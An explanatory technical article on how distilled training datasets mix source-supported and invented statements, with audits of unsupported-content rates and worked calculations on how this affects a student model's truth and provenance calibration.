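# Distilled datasets that mix sourced and invented statements, and what they do to a student model's confidence

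## What it means for a dataset to mix sourced and invented statements

Distillation means training one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make a small, cheap model behave like a large one, or to give a model knowledge of particular documents. In many projects the teacher writes the training data with a document in front of it, such as an encyclopedia article, a contract or a product listing. A statement is sourced if a document in front of the teacher supports it and invented if none does, though an invented statement may still be true. Provenance blurring occurs when both kinds go into the dataset under the same label or in the same format, so that the data does not indicate to the student which statements had a document behind them.

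In a fictional example, a passage in a local history states that the Harle Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry. A developer asks a teacher model to extract the facts. The model returns two statements, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that an engineer called Thomas Orrin designed it. The passage contains nothing about a designer, but both statements go into a field called "extracted facts".

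### From the passage to the student

A prompt that lists fields to fill can lead the teacher to invent values for them. Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, asked seven models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to extract 17 fields, such as dam name and minimum flow, from US hydropower licences. The basic prompt allowed a null value for anything absent, but the smaller models tended to supply plausible values anyway. Perfect recall became a warning sign, because a model that never leaves a field empty can achieve it while inventing many values.

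*SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) gives a real example of a record that mixes sourced and invented statements. The teacher model received a listing for a laptop microphone (right-angled, flat frequency response, 1/8-inch connector) and wrote a customer review from it. The review keeps all three features but invents an owner who reports two months of satisfactory use and some distortion when moving around. This did little harm in that project because the student only had to learn which product category a review belongs to. The invented details could do more harm to a student that learns to write or answer questions from the same text. Unsupported content is not rare. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a one-billion-parameter generator without special training gave unfaithful answers 57.0% of the time when it reformatted documents.

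At this point the label no longer separates the date from the designer, but the passage is still beside the output, so anyone can compare the two. A filter can make that comparison only if it is given the passage. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, tested several filters on 3,507 dialogue responses with known faithfulness labels. With their largest judge model, a filter that read the exact source passage reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is best) of 0.614. A filter that scored only general quality reached 0.184, largely because it threw out faithful responses. They also report that none of the major curation libraries keeps an explicit record linking each sample to its source passage, so a developer who wants to use the better filter later may have to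 search for the passage again.

Some filters check whether a claim is correct, not whether the source supports it. The pipeline in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes incorrect claims and merges the rest into a training document, so Orrin's name would pass if he really did design the bridge, even if the source never mentions him. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that one polished response can mix supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict on the whole response cannot separate. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, splits each doubtful entry into single facts and checks each one against its source. Applied to the bridge record, this method would keep the date and send the designer's name to a second model for correction or removal. The teacher's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for such a check. *The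 impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) used the least probable token in an extraction to flag errors, but this missed some wrong extractions in which every token had high probability.

After filtering, the developer removes the passage, so the training row contains only a question about the Harle Bridge and an answer that gives the year and the designer. Both statements already had the same label, but a comparison with the passage could still have shown which was sourced and which was invented. Without the passage, nothing in the row can show this. The student then learns to predict "1931" and "Orrin" by the same rule, and the formal arguments about its confidence start from that fact.

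Some pipelines keep the source passage in some rows. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its memorization rows ask the student to answer from memory, while other rows supply up to ten retrieved passages and require an answer that cites them. In a fifth of the memorization queries, the target is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn always to answer. These targets help with questions that have no good answer, but they do not mark invented details inside answers that look good.

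### Sourced, true, and already known

Three questions about the designer's name are easy to confuse: whether the passage supported it, whether it is true, and whether the student knew who the designer was before training. The answers vary independently, as different versions of the bridge record show.

| What happened | Sourced | True | Student already knew the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
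| The teacher copies 1931 for a bridge the student knows well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher copies 1931 for a bridge the student has never met | Yes | Yes | No |
| The passage misprints the year as 1913 and the teacher copies it | Yes | No | No |
| The teacher adds the right designer from memory, and the student knew him too | No | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher adds the right designer from memory, and he is new to the student | No | Yes | No |
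| The teacher makes up a designer for a bridge the student has never met | No | No | No |

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish sourced from true in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Their faithfulness test flags an answer if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Their correctness test flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific factual claim that is false. The two tests agree on a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail, and a wrong answer. They disagree when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, which is Orrin's case if he did design the bridge. On 900 human-labelled answers, automated judges given a faithfulness-style prompt erred mostly by flagging answers that people had accepted as correct. A correctness prompt brought the judges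 closer to the human labels for most pairings of judge and answering model.

Text can agree with its source and still be false, as when the source contains a misprint. *HalluLens* (2025) makes this point about facts that have gone out of date. The correctness test of Valjakka and colleagues would not catch such errors, because it counts any contradiction of the reference as an error and so treats the reference as correct.

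Whether an answer was already known depends on the student, so it cannot be determined from the dataset alone. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) test for knowledge by asking a model the same question repeatedly. They count consistently right answers as knowledge and consistently wrong ones as ignorance. As a check, they nudged the models' internal activations towards factual answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but less than 8% of the errors that came from ignorance, so the test does seem to detect a real difference. A training example is unfamiliar if the student did not already know its answer.

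The second and fifth rows of the table matter most here. In both, the student sees a true answer that its prior knowledge doesn't support. One answer was based on a passage and the other was not, but they look the same to a student that never sees the passage. An experiment that varies only truth, or only familiarity, therefore provides at best indirect evidence about sourcing.

Whether a statement is sourced is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced sentences back to their source documents and sorted the links into quotation, compression (paraphrase or summary), inference and others. "The bridge opened in the early 1930s" would be a compression of the passage, and "the bridge is older than the Second World War" would be an inference from it. Their annotators agreed more on which source sentences a statement came from than on the type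 of link. Here, a statement counts as sourced if it follows from the passage, but any real audit will have borderline cases.

### Three ways to distil

How much of the teacher's uncertainty reaches the student depends on the kind of distillation. Song and Zheng (2026) describe the main kinds in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

The simplest form of distillation uses sampled text. The teacher writes a response, and the student learns to predict it token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Suppose that when the teacher reaches the designer's name, it gives "Orrin" a probability of 0.5 and two other surnames 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples "Orrin", the record contains only that name, with no sign of the alternatives. Sampling the same answer a hundred times would roughly reproduce the proportions in the data, but a dataset with one record per passage contains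 only one sample.

The second form uses the teacher's token probabilities. At each position the student minimises

ℓ = −Σₐ q(a | c) log π(a | c)

where c is the text so far, q(a | c) is the teacher's probability for token a, and π(a | c) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two distributions match, so the student learns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher's hesitation survives, which is a real gain over sampled text. The reason for it does not. A probability of 0.98 looks the same whether the teacher read the answer in the passage or remembers it, rightly or wrongly, from its own training.

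In the third form, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities along the way. If the student begins "The Harle Bridge opened in 1927", the teacher's guidance applies to that mistaken beginning, which a fixed set of teacher answers might never contain. The usual loss here is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that weights each token by the student's probability for it; the second form in effect weights by the teacher's. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, show what this does to new facts. The push that a token receives is proportional to

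π(a) · [log(π(a) / q(a)) − D]

where D is the total divergence at that position. As π(a) approaches zero, so does the push. A student that finds "1931" very unlikely therefore learns it slowly, however sure the teacher is, and the same goes for "Orrin".

### Open-book and closed-book students

A student can answer far more questions when it has the passage in its input (open-book) than when it does not (closed-book). Cho and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about research papers before any training on those papers, and it scored an F1 of 0.764 with the paper in its input and 0.148 without.

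An open-book student learns from the bridge record how to use documents. The year is in the input and the designer is not, so the student could in principle learn to tell them apart. But training on this record rewards the student for adding a name that the passage doesn't contain. The resulting fault is unfaithfulness to the passage, which a reader can catch by checking the output against it.

A closed-book student has to store both the sourced and the invented statements in its weights, with no passage to check them against. The teacher here has privileged context, meaning information that it sees while producing the targets but that the student lacks in use. Some methods create this gap on purpose. For example, the procedure in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) cuts a document at a sentence boundary and gives the first part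 to a frozen copy of the model. It then trains the student to match the copy's predictions for the rest without seeing the first part.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a document with each short factual question, then asked where the answer had come from. With a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. With an irrelevant document, they gave the same answer and named their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed this report. The report did change, in every eligible case, when the researchers copied in the stored internal state from a run that had processed the same question and answer beside a different document. So the report depended on a trace the models had formed while answering, not on a fresh look at the document.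 This suggests that a closed-book student lacks such a trace. When asked about the Harle Bridge, it has no passage to process, so anything it reports about a source has to come from what training left in its weights.

### Two kinds of calibration

A model has good truth calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence should be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that "confidence" can mean the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words, or behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on another.

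Provenance calibration concerns whether a statement has a source, rather than whether it is correct. Of the statements to which a model assigns an 80% chance of having a source, about 80% should have one. For an open-book student, the source is the passage in its input. For a closed-book student, it must be a document from which the training data was derived, which someone can verify only if the developer kept a record.

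The same measures serve for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Say a student answers ten questions. It states 0.9 on five of them and gets three right, a gap of 0.3. It states 0.6 on the other five and again gets three right, a gap of zero. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

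The Brier score is the average squared distance between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the same ten answers, the five at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65, and the five at 0.6 contribute 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. The score is 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. Lower is better on both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can disagree, which matters for provenance. A student that gets six of ten questions right and states 0.6 confidence on all ten has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Its confidence gives no hint which answers to trust, a weakness that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes. A student that states 0.9 on the six right answers and 0.1 on the four wrong ones has a worse ECE, 0.10, but a better Brier score, 0.01.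 *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A dataset might contain 100 statements in the style of the bridge record, 70 sourced and 30 invented, with all the sourced ones and 20 of the invented ones true. A student that gives every statement a 90% chance of being true has a truth ECE of zero. If it also gives every statement a 100% chance of having a source, its provenance ECE is 0.30. Lowering that chance to 70% for every statement would bring the provenance ECE to zero, but the student still couldn't distinguish sourced statements from invented ones, and its Brier score for provenance would reflect this at 0.21.

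*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) has already computed ECE on sources, using a tool that compares each sentence of a model's output with the input documents and estimates where it came from. On 63 sentences from gpt-4o-mini, the tool's fast method identified the right type of source 79% of the time, with an ECE of 0.452. An exhaustive method was right only 41% of the time but was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.099. These confidences come from an outside tool, though, while provenance calibration concerns what the model itself claims.

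In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word, and asked after a delay who had supplied it. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, often crediting the user with words they had produced. Across the delayed tests, with and without feedback, a model's confidence in its attribution had almost no relation to whether the attribution was correct. The models still had all the words in the conversation, whereas a closed-book student does not have its teacher's passage.

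## How much unsupported content existing datasets contain

Training data already mixed sourced and invented statements before language models wrote much of it. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three collections of conversations: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. In each, crowdworkers discussed a topic with a text about it in front of them. Much like a teacher model, they had a document to draw on and were free to add to it.

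Two linguists compared samples of the responses with the texts, including 200 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia. They labeled a response "entailment" if the text supported all of it, "hallucination" if a reader could not verify it from the text, even if it was true, and "partial hallucination" if it mixed the two. Two more labels covered generic replies, such as "Sounds good", and uncooperative replies, which the text supported but which did not fit the conversation. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of responses were hallucinations and 42.3% were partial hallucinations, 62.0% in total. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 responses put the total at 74.4%.

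The three collections had similar rates of unsupported content, although their source texts averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia and 215 and 300 in the other two. Short source texts therefore do not explain these figures. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences, rather than factual claims, made up between 50.9% and 61.5% of the hallucinations, depending on the collection. The rest included outside facts that the writers brought in, and an invented designer for the Harle Bridge would belong there too.

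Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL on each collection. DoHA attends to the text and the conversation separately, and CTRL is a GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards supported content. The same linguists judged 200 responses for each collection. The table gives the share of these responses with any unsupported content.

| Collection | Human writers | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
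| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 gave responses with unsupported content 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the human writers did. CTRL roughly matched the human writers on two collections, where the differences are too small to mean much in samples of this size. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL produced far less unsupported content, but 42.0% of its responses were uncooperative, and most of those copied large parts of the text. GPT-2 also changed the mixture. Wholly unsupported responses rose from 19.7% among the human writers to 66.0% for GPT-2, while partly unsupported ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%.

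This is evidence that models trained on data that mixes sourced and invented statements can produce a larger share of invented content than the data contains, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the data. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the sampling method and patterns learned in pretraining also contributed. Separating these causes requires experiments that train models on deliberately hallucinated labels. All three models had the source text in their input, so the result concerns open-book students.

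### Between sourced and invented

The label "partial hallucination" covers responses that mix sourced and invented statements, but it does not help with a single statement that goes slightly beyond its source. The TROVE scheme of Zhu and colleagues is more detailed. It has four types of link between a sentence and its sources (quotation, compression, inference and others), and one sentence can have several links of different types. GPT-4o proposed the links for 5,199 English and Chinese sentences, and eight graduate students corrected them.

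One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is a sentence about a library with "self-service book lending and returning machines". The source mentions LED touch screens for borrowing, returning, reserving and searching for books. Zhu and colleagues call this link an inference, and most readers would probably accept it. A strict auditor could call the machines an invention, because the source leaves open that a touch screen may only record a loan that a librarian then handles.

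The inference category also includes "expansion", a label for sentences that add new details to their source. It was one of ten labels GPT-4o could choose from, which the researchers then merged into four. "The bridge, a design by Thomas Orrin, opened in 1931" could therefore count as an inference from a passage that gives only the year. The instructions to GPT-4o also required every element of a sentence to appear in its sources, which an expansion cannot satisfy.

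Automatic labelling is unreliable here. When GPT-4o classified links from retrieved sentences, it mislabelled 311 of 672 inferences as compressions and labelled only 299 correctly. TROVE can't show how often datasets contain invented statements either, because Zhu and colleagues built it from existing public datasets and describe it as free of hallucinations.

When the source record neither confirms nor contradicts much of a dataset, the measured rate of unsupported content depends on who judges it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared 366 model-written accounts of days in a person's life with the documented record. Only 12 contained a scene that the record confirmed, and 19 contradicted the record. The original audit classed 62.0% as invented scenes with real people, employers and settings. When three raters independently judged a sample, the share in that class ranged from 43%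 to 82%.

The measured share of unsupported content also depends on how claims are counted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims that models back with verbatim quotes, calls a claim an "unsupported addition" when its quote supports only part of it. A strict rule counts such a claim as unsupported, while a lenient rule counts it as supported. If the bridge record is treated as one claim, its unsupported share is 100% under the strict rule and 0% under the lenient one. If an auditor splits it into one claim about the date and another about the designer, the share is 50%.

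### Pipelines that extract text and then add to it

Some pipelines have a model add content to the source material. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built the WebInstruct dataset from questions and answers already on the web. A classifier and GPT-4 first narrowed a web crawl to 18 million documents, mostly from sites likely to have such material. The language model Qwen-72B then extracted about 5 million question-answer pairs. Many of the answers had no explanation, so Qwen-72B and a Mixtral model rewrote the pairs and tried to fill in the missing reasoning, which produced 10 million pairs.

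These additions differ in whether they follow from the extracted question and answer. One extracted answer gave only the distance from a point to a line. The rewritten version adds the standard formula and substitutes the numbers, which follows from the question. Another extracted answer listed luster, streak, breakage and hardness as ways to classify minerals. The rewritten version adds crystal form, density and chemical composition, which are true but do not follow from the extracted answer. Yue and colleagues present both rewrites as good cases.

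Human annotators compared 50 rewritten pairs with the extracted ones. They judged 78% improved and found that 10% introduced hallucinations. Five pairs out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The share of answers with unsupported additions is probably higher than 10%, since the minerals answer counts as a success.

Neither the paper nor the dataset card describes any labels marking the added text. The card, *WebInstruct (Subset)* (2024), covers about 2.3 million of the pairs and documents separate fields for the extracted and rewritten versions, so a developer can find the additions by comparing the two. If a student is trained only on the rewritten fields, its training data combines the extracted and added text in one continuous answer.

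*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) keeps much closer to the source. Its pipeline has produced more than a billion question-answer pairs from web documents, and at least 80% of the text in each answer must be excerpted. To save computation, the model that writes the answers gives only the first and last words of each long excerpt, between a pair of tags, and a program fills in the rest. The tags separate copied text from the model's own words, but the finished answers no longer contain them. The remaining 20% can still include an invented statement. In a 40-word answer, that is up to eight words, which is enough for "Thomas Orrin designed it".

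These tags would mark only quotations, not faithful paraphrases. Dataset builders can also label statements as they generate them. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), a model wrote claims about long documents that were meant to be verifiable, unverifiable or contradictory. Three annotators checked the claims against the documents and agreed with between 97% and 99% of the labels in each class. The dataset needs these labels because it trains models to verify claims, but most question-answering datasets don't need them.

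*MIRIAD* (2025) describes millions of medical questions and answers that models wrote from research papers. The published records, *miriad 5.8M*, include the source passage and a link to the paper with each answer, so anyone can check whether the passage supports the answer. The developers later removed 23% of the 5.8 million pairs using filters for overall quality, so this figure is not a rate of unsupported answers.

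### Rates in model-written training data

Few audits of model-written training data directly measure how much of it is unsupported by its source. The closest is in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers EntiGraph, a method in which a model writes new text about the entities in a source document. The audit counted how many sentences the source supported, leaving out subjective ones. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a clinician's review of synthetic medical items, and *CLIPPER* (2025) reports a manual check of claims that a model wrote about books. The audit in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) is much larger, but it looked for factual errors rather than unsupported statements.

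| Audit | Sample | Judge | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Non-subjective sentences from EntiGraph | Comparison with the source document | 5.6% unsupported (95% interval 1.4% to 11.1%) |
| *MeditronFO* | 60 items | A clinician | 6.7% with a hallucination, 10.0% with a factual error |
| *CLIPPER* | 66 claims | Manual check | 16.7% with an error of some kind |
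| Yue and colleagues | 50 rewritten pairs | Human annotators | 10% with a new hallucination |
| *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | 10,000 documents per corpus | A language model | 15.1% and 8.7% with a factual error, against 1.8% of real documents |

The percentages cannot be ranked, because they count different things. The last row counts a document with one error in fifty sentences the same as a document with twenty errors. The errors in *CLIPPER* include duplicates and misattributions, so the unsupported share there may be well below 16.7%. Still, careful pipelines seem to leave unsupported content in roughly one record in ten or twenty, and careless ones do much worse. In *CLIPPER*, a simpler prompt produced only 26.9% error-free claims, compared with 83.3% for the full method. The untrained one-billion-parameter generator is also at the high end, with unfaithful answers 57.0% of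 the time.

Part of this spread may come from how closely the text follows its source's wording. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three language models to judge claims that a search system made about videos. Claims that shared fewer nouns with the transcript, or were less similar to it in meaning, were more often unsupported. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that pipelines that copy most of their text produce less unsupported content than those that generate explanations.

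Large audits need automatic judges, which can both miss support for a claim and fail to catch invented content. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators rechecked 300 claims that an automatic tool had compared with web evidence. Among the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the tool's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI answers to medical questions, the classifier agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the classifier had missed. In *MeditronFO*, two language models given the same 60 items as the clinician each caught only one of the four hallucinations.

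A little arithmetic shows why a judge that is too strict on single claims can still report too low a rate. Suppose the 97% and 65% applied to a whole dataset. If the judge flagged 20% of the claims, the true unsupported share would be

0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 15.4%

so the audit would overstate the problem. If it flagged only 2%, the true share would be

0.02 × 0.65 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.2%

or about twice the reported figure. The few wrong "supported" labels matter more when nearly every claim gets that label. A very low automatic rate therefore needs a human check of the claims that passed, as well as those that failed.

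The choice of reference material matters as much as the choice of judge. *CLIPPER* reports that a language model found 98.5% of the dataset's reasoning chains grounded, but the model checked them against chapter outlines rather than the books, so it would miss mistakes carried over from an outline. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share shown to be false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. The paper attributes the drop in confirmed claims to a lack of external evidence for what the models know about obscure subjects. That may be right, but false claims are also hard to refute when evidence is scarce, so the low false rate doesn't show that the unverifiable claims are true.

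Even a perfect audit of a dataset would not show how confident a student trained on it would be. Two students could train on the same bridge records and name an unsupported designer equally often, one with a stated confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. Benchmark scores do not measure this confidence either. Training on WebInstruct raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 11.2% to 36.7%, which shows that the data was useful despite its unmarked additions, but not whether the model could tell sourced answers from those that a rewriting model had supplied.

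## What theory predicts about the student's confidence

Whether a passage supported an answer is a hidden variable for the student. It affected the text of the dataset, but no field records it. Write x for what the student sees, such as the question "Who designed the Harle Bridge?", and y for the answer. Across the dataset, the answers follow a mixture of two distributions:

p(y | x) = P(sourced | x) · p(y | x, sourced) + P(invented | x) · p(y | x, invented)

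The student learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y | x), where π is again the student's probability. This average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the answers are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ π) is zero only when π equals p, so a student with enough data and capacity learns the mixture. Because the loss depends only on the mixture, two datasets with identical rows train identical students, even if Orrin comes from a passage in one and the teacher invented him in the other.

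Suppose the student cannot tell a thousand small county bridges apart, and that 70% of the answers about their designers are sourced and 30% are invented. "Orrin" makes up 10% of the sourced answers but 40% of the invented ones, because the teacher defaults to a familiar name. The student then learns to give "Orrin" a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. By Bayes' rule, 0.12 / 0.19, or about 63%, of the "Orrin" answers are invented, but the student cannot recover this figure from 0.19, because a fully sourced dataset in which 19% of the answers were "Orrin" would produce the same probability.

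### How closely real training follows the formula

Real models can represent only some distributions, and training rarely reaches the exact minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a form of calibration follows from a weaker condition. A model is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment to its outputs would reduce its loss by much. They argue that well-trained neural networks plausibly meet this condition. The guarantee is relative to the data, so a student that gives "Orrin" a probability of 0.19 is calibrated in this sense if 19% of the dataset's answers to such questions are "Orrin", whether or not those answers are true.

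*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tests the mixture formula fairly directly. Transformers were trained from scratch on text that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solutions half of the probability. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave them 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus. In larger models, a learnable false rule moved the correct share from 5 points above half to 7 points below. The formula is therefore a good first approximation, and departures from it depend on how regular the errors are. A teacher's inventions are probably more regular than random errors, since a model that has to invent a designer's name tends to reuse the same plausible ones.

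The same experiment shows how a test can make a student look better than it is. When the correct solution was compared with a single wrong one, the correct one won in 87.4% of pairs. Much of that advantage arose because the errors varied, so each wrong answer was rare. A test that compares the true designer with one false name would have the same flaw.

### Writing "extracted" or stating 76%

The mixture describes the student's token probabilities. What the student writes about its own answers can be quite different. Take 100 statements, again with 70 sourced and all true and 30 invented, but with only six of the invented ones (20%) true. The share of true statements is

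0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76

All 100 statements are labelled "extracted", so a student that minimises cross-entropy on these records learns to write "extracted" every time. If a reader takes the label as a claim of certainty, the student overstates the chance that a statement is true by 24 percentage points and the chance that it has a source by 30.

Another student might state a 76% chance of truth for every statement. Its truth calibration is perfect, although the right figure is 100% for the sourced statements and 20% for the invented ones. The student cannot learn to write "76%" from the records, because that figure appears in none of them. It would need further training that compares its answers with the truth.

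That training would still not give the student provenance calibration. If the student also gave 76% as the chance that a statement has a source, its estimate would be 6 points too high, and the gap would grow as the teacher's guesses improved.

The text itself may contain a clue. Suppose that half of the sourced statements and 80% of the invented ones mention a person by name, and that within each group this cue is unrelated to truth. The cue then appears in 35 sourced and 24 invented statements, 59 in all, so

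P(invented | cue) = 24 / 59 ≈ 41%

P(true | cue) = (35 + 0.2 × 24) / 59 ≈ 67%

For the 41 statements without the cue, the chance that a statement is invented falls to about 15%, and the chance that it is true rises to about 88%. The table compares four students on the original 100 statements, using the calibration measures defined earlier.

| Student | Truth ECE | Truth Brier | Provenance ECE | Provenance Brier |
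| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "extracted" every time, read as 100% | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| States 76% true and 70% sourced every time | 0 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Adjusts both figures to the cue | 0 | 0.172 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Knows which statements are sourced | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain in calibration comes from no longer claiming certainty about every statement. The cue adds little, even though it is 30 percentage points more common in invented statements than in sourced ones. Only knowledge of the source brings the Brier scores close to zero.

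### When a student benefits from tracking the source

Training with cross-entropy leads a student to use such a cue only if the cue helps it predict more text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, using a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it learned to separate true from false internally, because this helped it predict what came next.

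The same could happen with sourcing. If some records were wholly sourced and others wholly invented, signs of invention early in a record would help a student predict the rest. But if the teacher invents one detail in every record, as in the bridge example, the earlier statements are much less help in predicting the later ones.

Whether each source is consistently reliable also matters. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on equations from simulated authors, each marked by a token. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two authors were reliable on all operators and two were unreliable on all of them. In another, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. In the first version, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) could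 predict whether the model's answer would be true, even for operators the probe hadn't been trained on. The probe did worse in the second version, where authors were not generally reliable or unreliable.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. The share of its answers to unrelated questions that were judged truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% with human judges. This suggests that the model had already learned some general difference between reliable and unreliable text, though the researchers note that some of the questions have superficial patterns, such as "no" often being the right answer.

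Reliable authors on the internet often share a style, which can help a model distinguish reliable statements from unreliable ones. A distilled dataset offers fewer such cues because one teacher writes both sourced and invented statements in the same voice. Even if a student learns to tell them apart internally, it still learns to write "extracted" after both, so a probe could detect a distinction that never appears in the student's answers.

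### What a second sample can reveal

A developer could make the difference more visible by asking the teacher twice. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, start from the fact that a calibrated model may give heads a probability of 50% for two reasons. It may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Training on one outcome per coin cannot separate these cases. Their method trains the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and lets it see one answer while predicting the other. The measure of what the model does not know is

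V = p(y | x) · [p(y second | y first, x) − p(y | x)]

where p(y second | y first, x) is the model's probability for an answer after seeing that answer once.

In the bridge records, suppose a closed-book student gives each of ten opening years a probability of 0.1. A teacher that reads the passage twice answers 1931 both times, so after seeing "1931" once, the student can predict the second answer with certainty, and V is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. If the teacher instead picks a designer at random from ten names each time, seeing "Orrin" once does not help the student predict the second name, and V is zero. The student can therefore learn that the year has a fixed answer that it doesn't know, while the designer is chosen at random.

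In tests that included a synthetic language task, Johnson and colleagues' method reliably detected false statements, although the training data contained none. They did not test sourcing, and the method would miss an invented designer if the teacher gave the same one every time. It also cannot be used on a dataset with one sample per passage.

### Imitating a better-informed teacher

The mixture formula also shows how imitation can teach unwarranted confidence. Let h stand for information that the teacher has and the student lacks, such as the contents of the passage. The teacher's answers come from p(y | x, h). The student fits their average over everything that h might have been:

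p(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · p(y | x, h)

Drawing an answer from this average is mathematically the same as guessing h first and then answering as if the guess were an observation. A closed-book student asked about an unfamiliar bridge in effect invents a passage and answers from it.

This failure can happen even when the student's token probabilities are well calibrated. The student might correctly give each of ten plausible years a probability of 0.1. But whichever year it picks, it will write an unhedged sentence like "The bridge opened in 1931", because the teacher was reading the date from a source and so didn't hedge. Someone who sees only that sentence can't tell that nine others were equally likely.

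The student also copies how often the teacher asks for help. A teacher that has the passage never replies that it would have to look up the date, so the student never learns to reply that way. When the student has more information than the teacher, it makes the opposite error and hedges or asks about things it already has. Neither error is easy to notice. For example, if a developer forgets to include some information in the student's input, the student fills the gap with a guess and its answers remain fluent.

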